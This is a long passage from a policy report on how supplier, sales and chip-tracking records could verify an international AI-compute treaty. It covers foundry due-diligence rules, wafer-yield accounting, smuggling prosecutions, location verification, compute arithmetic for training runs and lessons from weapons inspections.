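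Under the new rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a restricted data-centre chip. Exporting it to any country then requires a licence, unless the foundry can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

- The designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. A designer can also count as "authorised" if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, has no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agrees to supply information about its orders.
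- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted countries, and attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a second approved list, which began with 24 names, makes the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

Nobody has to count the transistors. The rule uses an approximation:

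approximate transistor count = transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre × area of the die in square millimetres

On a process that fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly the 7-nanometre generation, a die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 333 square millimetres. Dies for large accelerators are often twice that size. The real count is usually lower because designers don't fill the whole die at maximum density, but the foundry knows the process's maximum density and the die's area, so it can calculate the figure without relying on the customer's description. The limit applies to the total for all the dies in a package, so a customer can't avoid it by dividing a big chip into several small ones, provided the packaging company reports honestly.

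This rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's order. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorised designer, and a die big enough for the 910B would almost certainly have exceeded 30 billion transistors under the rule's formula. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence even if it had never suspected a link to Huawei.

A front company in Taiwan with a well-hidden Chinese owner would be harder to catch. For authorised designers, the foundry has to complete a vetting form that covers whether the business is genuine and whether it appears on US screening lists. The form also covers warning signs, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. A carefully prepared front company can avoid most of these signs.

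Every quarter, the foundry must also send the Bureau of Industry and Security a report on its sales of restricted chips to authorised designers. The report gives each designer's name and address, the completed vetting form, the product names and the quantities sold. An inspectorate would want routine reporting much like this. But the reports go to the US government, and they leave out sales to approved designers such as Nvidia and AMD, which an inspectorate would most need to count the world's accelerators. Those sales are left out because the US government has already vetted the companies.

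### What changed in November 2026

For more than a year, the due-diligence rule's legal position was uncertain. The worldwide licence requirement it relies on first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of export controls also issued in January 2025. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce those controls. Moolenaar warned in August 2026 that foundries might take this as permission to ignore the due-diligence rule too, although as far as his committee knew they had continued to follow it. The agency plainly regarded the rule as in force. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status. After that date, a designer that has applied can count as authorised for only 180 days.

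A further rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, removed most of the doubt. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption about advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also narrows the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. An article in a South Korean technology newspaper, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), reports that the route through approved packaging companies is now much narrower. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries.

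The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed people, reports that TSMC responded to the new rule by immediately ordering a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Before the rule, TSMC could clear some Chinese designs itself after checking their technical characteristics. Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect.

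TSMC's staff must now look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. These checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in places such as Taiwan, Europe and South-east Asia. TSMC should learn more about who is behind its remaining orders, but it will see far fewer new designs from Chinese AI companies, which will have to turn to Chinese foundries such as SMIC, if those have capacity. An inspectorate interested in China's chips will gradually find TSMC's files more useful for tracing past designs than current ones.

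### From wafers to accelerators

Customer checks deal with who is buying. To find out whether the declared number of accelerators is right, an inspectorate could draw up a material balance, as nuclear inspectors do. The foundry can supply the number of finished wafers directly, so nobody has to estimate it from machine time. The calculation is then:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

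Foundries rarely publish yields, so the example below uses round, invented figures for one design over one year. Each accelerator has two processor dies and eight stacks of memory.

| Stage | Assumption | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Finished wafers | Taken from lot records | 25,000 |
| Dies before testing | 80 per wafer | 2,000,000 |
| Working dies | 60% yield | 1,200,000 |
| Packages started | 2 dies each | 600,000 |
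| Memory stacks used | 8 per package started | 4,800,000 |
| Finished accelerators | 95% survive packaging | 570,000 |

The number of wafers should be nearly exact, and anyone with the layout can count the dies on a wafer. Yield is much less certain because it usually improves as a plant gains experience with a design, and it varies from lot to lot. Foundries often sell whole wafers, in which case the customer or its testing contractor may have the only full set of test results.

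A dishonest customer could exploit this by declaring working dies as rejects. The next table shows how much it could hide by declaring a yield of 60 per cent when the true yield was higher.

| True yield | Undeclared working dies | Accelerators they could make | Extra memory stacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 20,000 | 9,500 | 80,000 |
| 65% | 100,000 | 47,500 | 400,000 |
| 70% | 200,000 | 95,000 | 800,000 |

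Each percentage point of yield therefore changes the output by 9,500 accelerators, about enough to fill a data centre small enough that satellites begin to miss it. If inspectors knew the yield only to within five points, they could overlook almost 50,000 accelerators.

If inspectors could reconcile the memory makers' shipments to within 2 per cent, the largest diversion that could go unnoticed would fall by about three-quarters, from 47,500 accelerators to 11,400. To build 47,500 hidden accelerators, the customer would need 400,000 extra memory stacks, about 8 per cent more than the 4.8 million it had declared. A 2 per cent margin is 96,000 stacks, enough for 12,000 extra packages and, after packaging losses, 11,400 accelerators.

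This works only if the hidden accelerators use memory from suppliers that report to the inspectorate. A customer could use old stockpiled memory or buy it from a Chinese manufacturer. It could also store the dies for later use, since bare silicon keeps for years.

Packaging capacity is a weaker check. If the packaging plant could start 660,000 packages a year and declared 600,000, it would have room for another 60,000, and the 47,500 hidden accelerators would need only 50,000. To detect the extra packages, inspectors would have to see the plant's production records, and the customer could still send the dies to a different plant.

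Counting the rejects may be the best way to reduce the uncertainty about yield. In the example, a declared yield of 60 per cent implies 800,000 rejected dies. If the customer had secretly kept 100,000 working dies, the pile would be short by an eighth, unless the customer had added scrap from elsewhere. Inspectors could require the testing company to keep rejects under seal until someone had counted them and retested a sample. The parties would first have to agree on what counts as a reject, because chip companies often switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell it as a slower product.

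None of these checks at the foundry would have caught Sophgo, because TSMC delivered every wafer to the customer that had ordered and paid for it. The discrepancy was at Sophgo, which had received perhaps two million working dies but would have had no matching stock or sales of its own accelerators. An inspectorate would have to extend its accounting beyond the foundry and ask the buyer to show what it had built.

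## What is recorded about AI chips after they are sold?

Every accelerator leaves the factory with a serial number, and Nvidia's data-centre chips also hold a unique identifier that software can read. An inspectorate could in principle use these numbers to trace a chip from owner to owner, but the records are usually reliable only for the first sale or two. After that, tracing depends on what buyers choose to disclose.

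### What each company can see

A chip designer knows who it sold a chip to, but that buyer is often a server builder, not the company that will run the chip. If the chip later fails and its owner makes a warranty claim, the designer also gets the serial number and a return address. A claim from an unexpected country would be a useful clue, but the owner of a smuggled chip can avoid giving it by having the chip repaired elsewhere. Reuters reported in July 2025 that small firms in Shenzhen were doing good business repairing Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow China to buy.

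Software downloads are weaker evidence, because anyone can download Nvidia's ordinary drivers and one copy can serve thousands of chips. Requests for technical support are more informative, because the customer has to describe the system that needs fixing.

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia has recently begun asking neoclouds, the cloud firms that buy its chips and rent out their computing power, for lists of their customers. Nvidia has not published the requirement and declined to comment.

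Server makers probably have the best records for linking a chip to a building. A typical AI server holds eight accelerators, and the maker needs to know which serial numbers went into which server to honour its warranty. For a large order, its engineers may also install the racks and return to service them, which gives the maker an address and the dates of each visit. A small buyer is more likely to collect a few boxes from a freight company, and the server maker may never visit.

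Distributors have invoices, packing lists and shipping papers. For goods under export control, they may also have an end-user statement, in which the buyer names the end user and promises not to pass the equipment on. The distributor can vouch for the payment and the first delivery, but the statement's information about later use comes from the buyer.

The trail tends to break in four places:

- **Resale.** The first owner sells servers second-hand and has no duty to tell the manufacturer.
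- **Leasing.** The chips stay at the declared address, but a customer in another country uses them over the internet.
- **Shell companies.** The buyer on the invoice exists only on paper, and it may have closed by the time anyone asks questions.
- **Transshipment.** The goods go to a freight forwarder in a third country, which sends them on under new papers.

Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an overseas data centre needs a licence to lease more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to Faisal. By the US government's scoring method, that is roughly 760 H100 chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers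 the risk of diversion higher than normal in those five countries. Each licence application will name an end user, so US records of these transactions should improve, at least for buyers who apply.

### Three smuggling cases

Criminal cases give some idea of which records remain reliable when a buyer lies. They include only detected schemes, so they are not a representative sample, and the accounts below are prosecutors' allegations.

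In August 2025, the US Justice Department announced charges against two people who ran a small company in El Monte, California. The company's export papers listed freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as recipients, but investigators found no payments from them in the bank records. The money had come from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, and one payment was for $1 million. According to the court papers, a US export officer also looked for a declared customer in Singapore and found no such company at the address.

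In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers came from Dell and Super Micro, were worth about $390 million, and went on from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister said the investigation began with an anonymous tip. Prosecutors said the end-user statements the suppliers had on file were false.

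The third case involves alleged deception during a physical inspection. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro over the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in South-east Asia. The prosecutors said at least $510 million worth had gone to China within a few weeks in 2025. To satisfy auditors, the group allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers and moved serial-number labels onto them, using a hair dryer to loosen the labels. Prosecutors had surveillance footage of the relabelling. The indictment did not charge Super Micro itself.

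An auditor who only compared stickers with a delivery list would have passed that warehouse. Switching on a random sample of the servers and reading the chips' identifiers would have been a much better test, because dummy servers have no chips to read. Inspectors would have to insist on this in advance, since operators don't like outsiders running software on their machines.

In the two 2025 cases, the supplier's own ledger showed nothing wrong. It became useful once someone could compare it with a bank transfer, an empty address or an insider's account. Some of that outside evidence was in Singapore, and governments outside the United States could contribute most at this stage of the supply chain by providing such evidence. Singapore and Malaysia have the customs entries and company registrations for a route on which American firms see only the outgoing shipments.

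Nvidia no longer disputes that smugglers are taking computers with its chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged this at a Senate hearing in December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### Tracing parts from missiles and drones

Weapons investigators have extensive experience tracing electronics through distributors. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, photographs the markings on each recovered part and asks the manufacturer to identify the buyer. If the manufacturer does, the investigators ask that buyer the same question, and continue until a company can't or won't reply.

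Investigators can sometimes trace goods far down the supply chain. *Tracing the Supply of Components Used in Islamic State IEDs* (2016) examined more than 700 parts of improvised bombs from Iraq and Syria and identified 51 companies in 20 countries that had made or handled them. Many of the last identifiable sellers were small traders in the region. Some goods reached Islamic State as little as a month after a lawful sale to such a trader. The final handover to the group generally left no paperwork that investigators could obtain.

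Markings can be informative even before a manufacturer replies. In January 2024, the same organisation documented more than 290 foreign electronic components in a North Korean missile that had hit Kharkiv, Ukraine. Most of the legible date codes were from 2021 to 2023, so North Korea had obtained the parts recently, despite years of United Nations sanctions. But a date code usually covers a whole production batch, which distributors may have split among hundreds of customers.

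AI accelerators should be easier to trace than these parts. A drone component may cost a few dollars and share its markings with thousands of others, while an accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and has a unique number, so its manufacturer could name the first buyer instead of a list of possible ones. But the number is hard to obtain, because investigators can recover components from missiles and drones but not from a secret data centre. Component tracing would therefore help an inspectorate mainly after it had found or seized some chips and wanted to know which dealer had supplied them and what else that dealer had sold.

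### How many chips have a known owner?

Epoch AI's estimates, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, show how much outsiders can learn about who owns AI chips without any company's internal records. Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to identified companies. Most of the rest, 3.36 million chips, are listed as "Other".

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales mostly from the revenue of firms such as Nvidia, then divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. The published figures are the middle values of a statistical model. Epoch can say roughly how many chips Microsoft owns, but it did not track individual chips and could not give an inspector any of their serial numbers.

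The "Other" category in Epoch AI's charts includes some well-documented smaller owners, such as Tesla, as well as unknown ones, so it is not a count of missing chips. Epoch AI says it has no comprehensive breakdown of the category. Some chips may be in transit. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, and if that customer is a server assembler, weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data centre.

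Epoch's estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips, but its world total probably includes them, because Nvidia still recorded an ordinary sale to somebody. They are most likely counted under "Other", and perhaps sometimes under a named company. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would be only 3 per cent of "Other", and nobody could detect it from these figures.

Ownership also reveals little about who is using a chip. When OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft, Epoch counts the chips as Microsoft's. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced a companion dataset that estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, but doesn't identify the unknown owners.

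An inspectorate with access to Nvidia's sales files could trace chips much better than Epoch, because it could work with individual serial numbers. It would ask every declared owner for a list of serial numbers, remove those from the list of all chips sold, and investigate the rest. Many of the remaining chips would be broken, stored in warehouses, or owned by small firms that were late in declaring them. But the sales files would name the first buyer of each chip, which would give inspectors a far better starting point than an estimate that 3.36 million chips belong to various owners.

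### Checking where a chip is

A serial number on a declaration does not prove that the chip is at the declared site. Inspectors could visit the site to check, or the chip could provide evidence of its location. Scher and Thiergart describe the usual proposal for the chip-based method, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply took.

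The measurement works because signals have a maximum speed. In optical fibre they cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = response time in milliseconds × 100

If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The operator of a chip in Shenzhen could not make it look closer than it is, because they could delay a reply but not speed it up.

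The method is better at ruling out distant countries than at finding the building a chip is in. Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor are so close together that response times would hardly distinguish them. A slow reply is also inconclusive, because either distance or a congested network could cause it. The method also depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone could extract it, and another device near the server could then answer in the chip's place.

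A chip with no network connection will not respond. It may be broken, switched off, on an isolated military network or in a smuggler's warehouse. The inspectorate would also need the sales ledger to know which chips should be responding.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia used to say that it "cannot track products after they are sold". HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* quotes that statement, which the company made about small Jetson computers that had turned up second-hand. In 2025 Nvidia introduced a monitoring service for data centres, now called Fleet Intelligence. Its first announcement described the service as an optional tool that customers install themselves, mainly to keep their chips running well.

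The customer installs a small program on each server. The program sends data about the chips, including their power use, temperature and errors, to an online portal where the customer can view its chips by site. The service estimates location from the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. The estimate is about as accurate as one based on an internet address. Wccftech reports that it indicates the country and that Nvidia says the software contains no kill switch.

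On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to begin testifying in Congress, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the new programme departs from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

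Resellers may be fairly willing to install the software. Martin quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server firm with a base in Malaysia, who worried about delays for honest customers but would install it if it helped them get approval.

So far the software monitors a little over 100,000 chips, about half of one per cent of Epoch's world total. The new requirement applies to neoclouds, not to every foreign buyer, so a company that buys servers for its own use might not be covered, and a smuggler would not install the software.

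The software can use cryptography to check that a chip is genuine, but Nvidia's installation notes limit this feature to the Blackwell generation and newer. Chips from the previous generation, Hopper, such as the H100 and H200, can run the software without the check. Because the software is open source and runs on the customer's own servers, a determined operator could probably alter what it reports about Hopper chips. An inspectorate should treat the data on these chips as a convenient form of self-reporting and visit a sample of sites.

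### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress would turn some of this into law. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the original House version of the Chip Security Act, which would have required chip makers to build location verification into their chips before exporting them. The bill's main technical advocate is Bill Foster, a congressman and former particle physicist. He argues partly from existing practice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres.

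The main dispute has been about feasibility. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports both statements and adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that prototypes already work on H100 chips.

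Foster's argument is more convincing on country-level location, especially now that Nvidia is imposing its own software on customers. The industry's doubts carry more weight if the system has to withstand a government trying to extract keys from chips. A prototype that works for cooperative owners doesn't show whether it could.

The bill would leave room for weaker methods. According to Newsroom America, the draft allows for facility inspections, company attestations, or signals from the chip itself. If the Commerce Department accepted an attestation alone, it would be relying on the kind of signed statement that prosecutors in Singapore say was false. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft also excludes consumer hardware, does not require a kill switch, and postpones more invasive measures, such as telemetry, until after a feasibility study.

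As of 5 December 2026, the bill is not law. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that congressional leaders were expected to release the full text within days. If the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to write the detailed rules and decide which of the three methods exporters could use.

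Those rules would cover chips shipped abroad, and the results would go to the US government. An international inspectorate would need US consent to see those results, and would still need another source of information about chips inside the United States.

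## Can production and sales records reveal a training run?

Supplier records could help show whether a country had the means to carry out a banned training run, but not whether it had done so. Even if every accelerator had a known owner and address, inspectors would not know what it had computed. Several treaty proposals would still limit training itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations, such as multiplications) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²².

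### From machines to a training run

The inference from supplier records has four steps:

1. A country's lithography machines limit how many wafers its plants can finish.
2. The wafers limit how many accelerators it can build, after losses to faulty dies and packaging.
3. The number of accelerators and their speed limit its computing power.
4. Computing power and time limit how large a training run it could have carried out.

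Each step gives only a maximum, because a plant can leave machines idle or scrap wafers, and a chip's owner can use it for something other than training. The uncertainty also grows with each step, and an estimate that starts from lithography machines is already uncertain by a factor of about eight before it reaches the first chip. An inspectorate would do better to start from a count of accelerators if it has one. Even then, the maximum is too low if the country has chips missing from the records, such as smuggled ones.

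### A worked example

Suppose the records show that a company has received 100,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, had about that much computing power in September 2024. The operations available for training are:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of running

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for chips of this class. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real training run achieves, and they assume 15 to 35 per cent for the main phase of training. At 35 per cent for 90 days, the result is:

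100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations

This is 270 times the draft treaty's limit, which the chips would pass after about eight hours. It is about half of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run in its overview.

But the sales records would look the same in every row of this table:

| Use of the 100,000 chips over 90 days | Training operations |
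|---|---|
| One training run at 35% utilisation | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| One training run at 15% utilisation | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Running a finished model for its users | 0 |
| Sitting in a warehouse | 0 |
| Rented over the internet to a company abroad | Anything from 0 to 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

Colossus 1 has changed use. A South Korean investment bank, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the site mixed three generations of Nvidia chips and that the faster ones had to wait for the slower ones during training. Utilisation was reportedly 11 per cent, compared with 40 per cent or more at Google and Meta. In the example above, 11 per cent would give 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the figure in the first row.

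xAI, by then part of SpaceX, moved its main training work to a newer site. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 chips, and said the capacity would directly benefit its subscribers. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. The site thus went from training one company's models to serving another company's customers without a chip being sold, and Nvidia's sales ledger would not have changed.

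A large stock of chips is weak evidence of a large training run, because even companies that train large models use most of their computing for other things. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12 and 23 per cent. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and development and serving users in 2025. If the 10 per cent share still applied, final runs would have taken about a twentieth of the total.

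A small stock is more informative because it can rule out a violation. At 35 per cent utilisation, a country with 50 H100s could perform about 5.5 × 10²³ operations in a year, roughly half the draft treaty's limit. The same calculation can also expose a false declaration. If a company declared 10,000 H100s and then released a model as large as Grok 4, those chips would have needed more than four years to train it, so the company must have used others, though it might have rented them.

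### Delays, stockpiles and rented chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold. By the end of 2025, companies had sold chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these H100 equivalents were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. An inspector who compared sales with working data centres would therefore find a gap of 4 to 8 million that might be entirely innocent. But because of the delay, a sudden rise in a foundry's orders would be visible months before anyone could train on the chips.

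Old chip stockpiles shrink as a share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 40 per cent of the computing power ever sold is more than a year old, and 16 per cent is more than two years old. But a treaty limit is a fixed number of operations, and a chip from 2023 can contribute as much towards it as when it was new. If a treaty stopped chip production, the old chips' share would also stop shrinking.

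The company that owns the chips may rent them to another company. Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as the owner of the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates and OpenAI as its user. It names no user for DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia, which had about 280,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026. To identify the user, an inspectorate would need rental contracts and customer records from cloud companies, which are outside the chip supply chain.

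Distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, is a bigger problem for satellite monitoring than for monitoring through supplier records. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. The total number of chips in a country still limits the size of such a run, wherever the chips are, as long as the inspectorate counts those at small sites.

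### Evidence from inside the data centre

Avellar and Grunewald distinguish checks on where an exported chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Supplier records can contribute to the first two checks, but an inspectorate would need evidence from the data centre to determine what the chip is used for.

Electricity use is the simplest kind of evidence. Epoch AI puts the server power for an H100 at 1,275 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw almost 130 megawatts at full load. If the meter showed 20 megawatts for three months, most of the chips could not have been busy. Telling training from other heavy use is much harder. Scher and Thiergart expect a state could disguise its power consumption, although inspectors would do better with temporary access to the code, because they could then record the power use of known workloads.

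Network connections may be more useful, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that send text to users. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, but would not need to see any code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another network-based method, which would provide evidence of what a declared cluster had run. The paper does not cover undeclared chips, which supplier records could help find.

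A data centre's operator could also account for how its chips were used. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours, and a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 800,000 of them at 35 per cent utilisation. To show that no such run had taken place, the operator would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of the chip-hours. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the operator could leave over a third unexplained. Inspectors could test the accounts by repeating a sample of the declared work, but Scher and Thiergart note that this requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which they call "a tall order".

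These methods apply to sites that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a violator could develop a forbidden training method on a small hidden cluster, then use it in a permitted run on a large monitored one. The chip count and the size of the run might both be legal, so inspectors would have to review the training code to notice the method.

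### What happens when the limit falls

Koopmanschap and Barten separate three verification tasks: keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that the first two remain workable under a stricter limit, because inspectors deal with each known chip individually. Finding hidden chips gets steadily harder as the limit falls, because a smaller violation fits into a smaller building.

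Four of the eight proposals compared limit the number of operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues propose the strictest limit, 10²⁴ operations. Of the other three limits, one is 10²⁵ and two are 10²⁷. The table converts these limits into numbers of H100s at 35 per cent utilisation.

| Limit (operations) | Chips to reach it in 90 days | Chips to reach it in a year | Size of the 90-day site |
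|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 370,000 | 92,000 | About 37 times the size that satellites detect reliably |
| 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 920 | Too small for reliable detection by satellite |
| 10²⁴ | 370 | 92 | About four 12-metre containers |

The container comparison comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who say that 100 H100s fit into one container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. They cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw at least as much power as those 100 chips. Millions of ordinary commercial buildings have a similar load. They think even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if a state actively conceals the site.

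Better algorithms require a lower limit, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used only about four times the computing their limit allows. If new methods cut the computing needed for a dangerous model tenfold, a treaty would have to lower its limit tenfold to give the same protection, and 37 chips could then exceed it in 90 days. A given number of missing chips would matter much more, even though the supplier's count would be as accurate as before.

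Ordinary errors in the records matter more under a stricter limit, which weakens Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that chip tracking is "in principle threshold-agnostic". The claim would be true of a system that never lost a chip. They do concede that stealing chips in transit becomes easier when a violator needs fewer. A violator with 200,000 missing chips, or 1 per cent of the world total, would need more than 90 days to exceed a limit of 10²⁷. Under a limit of 10²⁴, the same chips could carry out more than 500 forbidden runs in that time. Comparing wafers with finished accelerators can easily miss tens of thousands of chips of a single design, so it is accurate enough for the looser limits but far too coarse for the strictest one. Koopmanschap and Barten are still right that, as the limit tightens, efforts to find hidden sites would fail before chip tracking does.

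### Is production concentrated enough to track?

Their case for tracking new chips depends on the small number of suppliers at the chokepoints. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at those few plants. Supply is concentrated by volume. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power.

Huawei is the most important exception for a treaty. SMIC can make Huawei's processors on immersion DUV machines, so ASML's monopoly on EUV doesn't control their production. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 report on a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses the company's own Ascend chips. A limit of 10²⁴ would require tracking almost all Chinese production, even if it is a small share of the world total, and the records are in China. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge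 that they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and that legal or commercial obstacles might arise before technical ones.

Even a dominant supplier can misunderstand its own sales, as TSMC's orders from Sophgo showed. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, but they note that new training methods could make those chips usable for a violation. Consumer chips are sold in ordinary shops to far more buyers. For now, production is concentrated enough to track most new accelerators outside China, but an inspectorate would need access to the plants to track those made in China.

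### Which treaty rules could the records support?

Supplier records are best suited to checking production caps, because foundries, memory makers and packaging firms already have to count what a cap would limit. Only two of the eight proposals include one. Drafters would have to choose the unit carefully, because a cap on the number of chips would let computing power grow with each new generation. By Epoch AI's measure, one of Nvidia's GB200 chips has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s.

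Sales records could also supply the first entries in a chip registry, although inspectors would have to check later changes of owner and location. The records would help somewhat in enforcing the draft treaty's ban on unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s, for instance by revealing a buyer who ordered 200. A buyer who split the order among a dozen small companies would be harder to spot. The ban leaves some room for error, since 16 H100s at 35 per cent utilisation would need almost six years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

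Production and sales records can show only whether a country had enough chips to break a limit on training runs. If it did, inspectors should look at its data centres. The records can't show whether a country is following rules about how a model behaves, such as a ban on models that help people make weapons, because the same chips can run a model that refuses such requests or one that doesn't. To check those rules, inspectors would have to test the model itself and, as Scher and Thiergart point out, make sure that the model they test is the one in use.

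## How have supplier records served weapons inspectors, from Iraq to the A.Q. Khan network?

Weapons inspectors have often had to work out what a state was doing from records of its purchases. In the 1990s, import records helped expose an Iraqi biological weapons programme that years of inspections had failed to prove. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Many firms had records of individual sales to his suppliers and middlemen, but the network traded for more than 15 years before international inspectors uncovered it.

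### The growth medium that Iraq could not explain

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check compliance. Iraq admitted only to a small defensive research programme with ten staff, and described Al Hakam, its main germ-weapons factory, as an animal-feed plant.

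This worked for a time. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Perry Robinson, 2007) cites former UNSCOM official Tim Trevan's account of an internal report on an April 1994 inspection. The report concluded that Al Hakam could not make biological weapons because it lacked the right containment facilities, and that UNSCOM now knew all there was to know about Iraq's biological activities.

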